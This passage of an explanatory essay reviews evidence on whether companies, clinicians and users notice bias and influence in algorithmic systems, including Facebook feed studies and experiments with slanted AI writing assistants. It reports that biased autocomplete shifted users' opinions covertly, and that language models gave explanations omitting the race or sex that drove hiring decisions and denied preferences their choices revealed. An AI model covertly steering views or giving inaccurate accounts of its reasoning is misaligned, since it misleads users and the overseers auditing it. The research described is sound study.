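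Testing can serve the same purpose if the tester chooses the measure afterwards. A 2023 study by Balayn and others, as summarised by Deng and colleagues, found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. Because fairness metrics often conflict, as they did for COMPAS, at least one is likely to be favourable.

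The law can give companies a reason not to test their systems for discrimination. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) contrast a Texas law, which holds companies liable only if they intended to discriminate, with a 2024 Colorado act that also covers unintentional discrimination. Where liability depends on intent, an internal report of a disparity could become evidence against a company that kept using the system, and a company that has never run a test has no such report. It would be hard to prove that any particular company avoided testing for this reason.

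### Warnings that changed nothing

An organisation that received a clear warning was aware of the problem, even if the public was not. At St George's, William Evans had raised concerns two years before Joe Collier's discovery, and Rotterdam's own tests had suggested the biases that journalists later found in its welfare model.

Meta had public warning of the problem in 2019, when Ali and colleagues published their evidence on Facebook's job ads. Three years later, Meta settled a discrimination case and agreed to change how it delivered some ads. Whatever the company knew before 2019, it can't have been unaware of the problem after that.

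Perhaps more often, staff notice a problem but do other work first, so a warning can have no effect even if nobody suppresses it. A senior data analyst interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that even when someone spotted a bias, fixing it was often not a priority. The interviewees also described testing for bias as something individuals did out of personal interest.

Hans de Zwart's warning to Amsterdam about migrant women was a prediction about something nobody had measured. It gave the city good reason to check, but it doesn't show that officials knew these women would be worse off.

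### Doctors, patients and recruiters

People who use a score at work may know less about it than its builder does. In 2021 the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality asked for comments on racial bias in medical algorithms. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (Jain, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 42 submissions, which described clinicians as only partly aware of the algorithms and their possible bias, and patients as largely unaware.

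Some of these algorithms use race openly. A standard formula for kidney function has included an adjustment for Black patients that could delay their access to a transplant. But patients may never see the formula. A researcher who interviewed women about a risk calculator reported that most learned only during the interview that it took race or ethnicity into account.

Clinicians often rely on professional societies and developers to vet algorithms, which is reasonable only if they test for bias. Jain and colleagues found that secrecy about commercial algorithms and their data could hide bias. Racial data are also unreliable because staff sometimes record a patient's race as self-reported without asking.

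The agency emailed about 170,000 people and organisations and received 42 submissions, only five of them from individuals. The evidence about patients therefore consists mainly of what organisations believe patients know.

Wilson and Caliskan tested whether recruiters would correct a biased recommendation. More than 500 people chose candidates for one of 16 occupations, some of them with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, they chose mostly white candidates 49.3 per cent of the time. When the AI favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, the figure was 90.4 per cent. When it favoured non-white candidates, people chose mostly non-white candidates 90.7 per cent of the time.

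This is strong evidence that people follow biased advice, but much weaker evidence that they don't notice the bias. A participant could see that every recommendation favoured one race and still follow them because the candidates seemed equally good or the choice had no consequences. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that people cannot adequately identify such biases, but the selection rates alone don't show whether participants missed the bias or noticed it and didn't object.

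### A feed that people thought was complete

*I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, by Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), is the best-known study of people who didn't know that a system was ranking anything. The researchers asked 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, whether they would see a story in their feed if a friend shared it with all her friends. They concluded from the answers and further questions that 25 users (62.5 per cent) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed. These users thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

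Eslami and colleagues then showed participants their own feeds beside a list of everything their friends had posted. Seven had wrongly thought that certain friends never posted, and others had taken a friend's apparent silence as a sign that they weren't close. These participants had blamed their friends for the absence of posts that the filter had hidden, and this had affected how they saw their friendships.

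Participants who used Facebook more actively were more likely to know about the filter, but years on the site made no clear difference. Aware participants opened the site about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven for the others. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Aware participants had only rough theories about how the filter worked. Some commented on their own posts because they thought this would get them a larger audience.

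Many participants were angry at first, but by the end of the session more than half appreciated the filter. When they could change a sample of the selection, they moved only 17 per cent of posts between "shown" and "hidden", but moved 43 per cent of their friends to a different level of visibility. Of the 30 participants who answered a follow-up two to six months later, 21 had begun to influence their feeds deliberately, through the settings or by changing how they interacted with friends. Six were less satisfied with the feed than before.

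We can't estimate from forty people in one part of Illinois how many Facebook users were unaware in 2015 that their feeds were ranked, let alone how many are now. Lisbon Council's *Attitudes towards social media algorithms* summarises a 2025 Euroconsumers survey of 3,351 people in five EU countries, in which 42 per cent reported not noticing that algorithms shape their feeds. The survey measured something different from the earlier study, since people can know that a feed is ranked without noticing the ranking as they scroll.

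### Opinions that moved without notice

The clearest evidence that people can miss a change in their own views comes from experiments led by Cornell University researchers. In the first, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

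Afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had written with the favourable model said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical model moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Participants also answered questions about the assistant:

| | The model shared their view | The model opposed their view |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" | 10% | 30% |
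| Agreed that the assistant "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument | 34% | about 20% |

People were less likely to notice a slant they agreed with, but more likely to report being influenced by it. Since they already agreed with the slant and accepted more of the assistant's suggestions, they may have meant that the assistant gave them useful arguments rather than that it changed their minds.

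Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, always in favour of testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise its purpose.

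People who had used the biased autocomplete held opinions almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone can't explain all of it.

The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggestions. They were not a random group, because they chose to reject the text. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further from the AI's position than average, which makes the result more convincing.

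The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so it could track changes in the same people. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left on some topics and right on others. Participants who saw the suggestions shifted their opinions in the direction of the suggestions, while those who wrote without them did not.

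Most people noticed neither the slant nor its effect. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The researchers expected warnings to help, as they have against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and debriefed others right after it, but neither reduced the shift. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which people are used to ignoring. But Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that the team told people the AI was biased and "nothing helped". If so, failing to spot the bias was probably not what made people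 susceptible to it. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might have to appear beside each suggestion to work.

The experiments don't identify why opinions shifted. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found the AI's arguments easier to remember. The experiments also don't show how long the shift lasts. The researchers made the models one-sided on purpose, so the results show that a slanted assistant can shift opinions but don't measure how slanted commercial assistants are.

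### Asking the model for its reasons

Operators may not learn what a language model favours by asking it to explain its decisions. Karvonen and Marks read the explanations for 63 hiring decisions that had changed with a candidate's race or sex, and none mentioned either. GPT-4o may also deny preferring any country's people, even though its choices implied a ranking when it was made to choose between them.

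An explanation is another output of the model and can be wrong about what produced the decision. The operator has a reason to investigate if it mentions a candidate's race, but learns very little if it doesn't, because the 63 explanations would have raised no suspicion either.

Asking a model for reasons before its answer can also change the decision, as it did in some of Karvonen and Marks's tests. An auditor who asks for explanations may therefore see different decisions from those an employer gets by asking only for a yes or no.

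### Measuring awareness

The wording of a question can reveal the answer. Eslami and colleagues' question about Sarah's post worked well because it didn't mention an algorithm. Asking people whether they notice algorithms shaping their feeds tells them that algorithms do so. The phrase "reasonable and balanced" combines two judgements, so a person who sees that every suggestion argues for one side might still agree because the arguments seem reasonable. It would be better to ask which side the suggestions favoured.

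To find out whether people know a system has influenced them, researchers need to measure both the influence and people's estimate of it. Glickman and Sharot did this by comparing participants' ratings of several programs with the programs' measured effects. A writing experiment could ask all participants, including those who wrote without an AI assistant, how far their opinion had moved, since writing an essay can itself change a person's mind. The difference between the groups' answers would give the assistant's perceived effect on the same scale as its actual effect.

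Asking people afterwards what they used to think is less reliable than measuring their opinions weeks in advance, as the 2026 experiment did. When Jakesch and colleagues asked afterwards in 2023, the answers differed slightly depending on which model people had used, even though the models had been assigned at random. Some participants had apparently revised their memory of their old opinion to fit the new one.

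Dated documents are better evidence of what builders and operators knew than interviews held after a scandal. Researchers can compare the date of a test result or complaint with the dates when the organisation launched, changed or stopped the system. The memo in which Evans was told to keep his concerns confidential is useful for this reason. Such records show what particular people knew, which may be more than their colleagues or directors did. A lack of records is harder to interpret, because it could mean that nobody suspected anything or that nobody wanted to put their suspicions in writing.

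Researchers can also disclose how a system works and observe what changes, if they measure awareness first. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which Airbnb hosts used an algorithm less once they knew it was biased, even if the bias had benefited them. In the Cornell experiment, disclosure did not reduce the shift in opinion. A study of disclosure should therefore record separately whether people keep using the system and whether their judgements return to what they had been.
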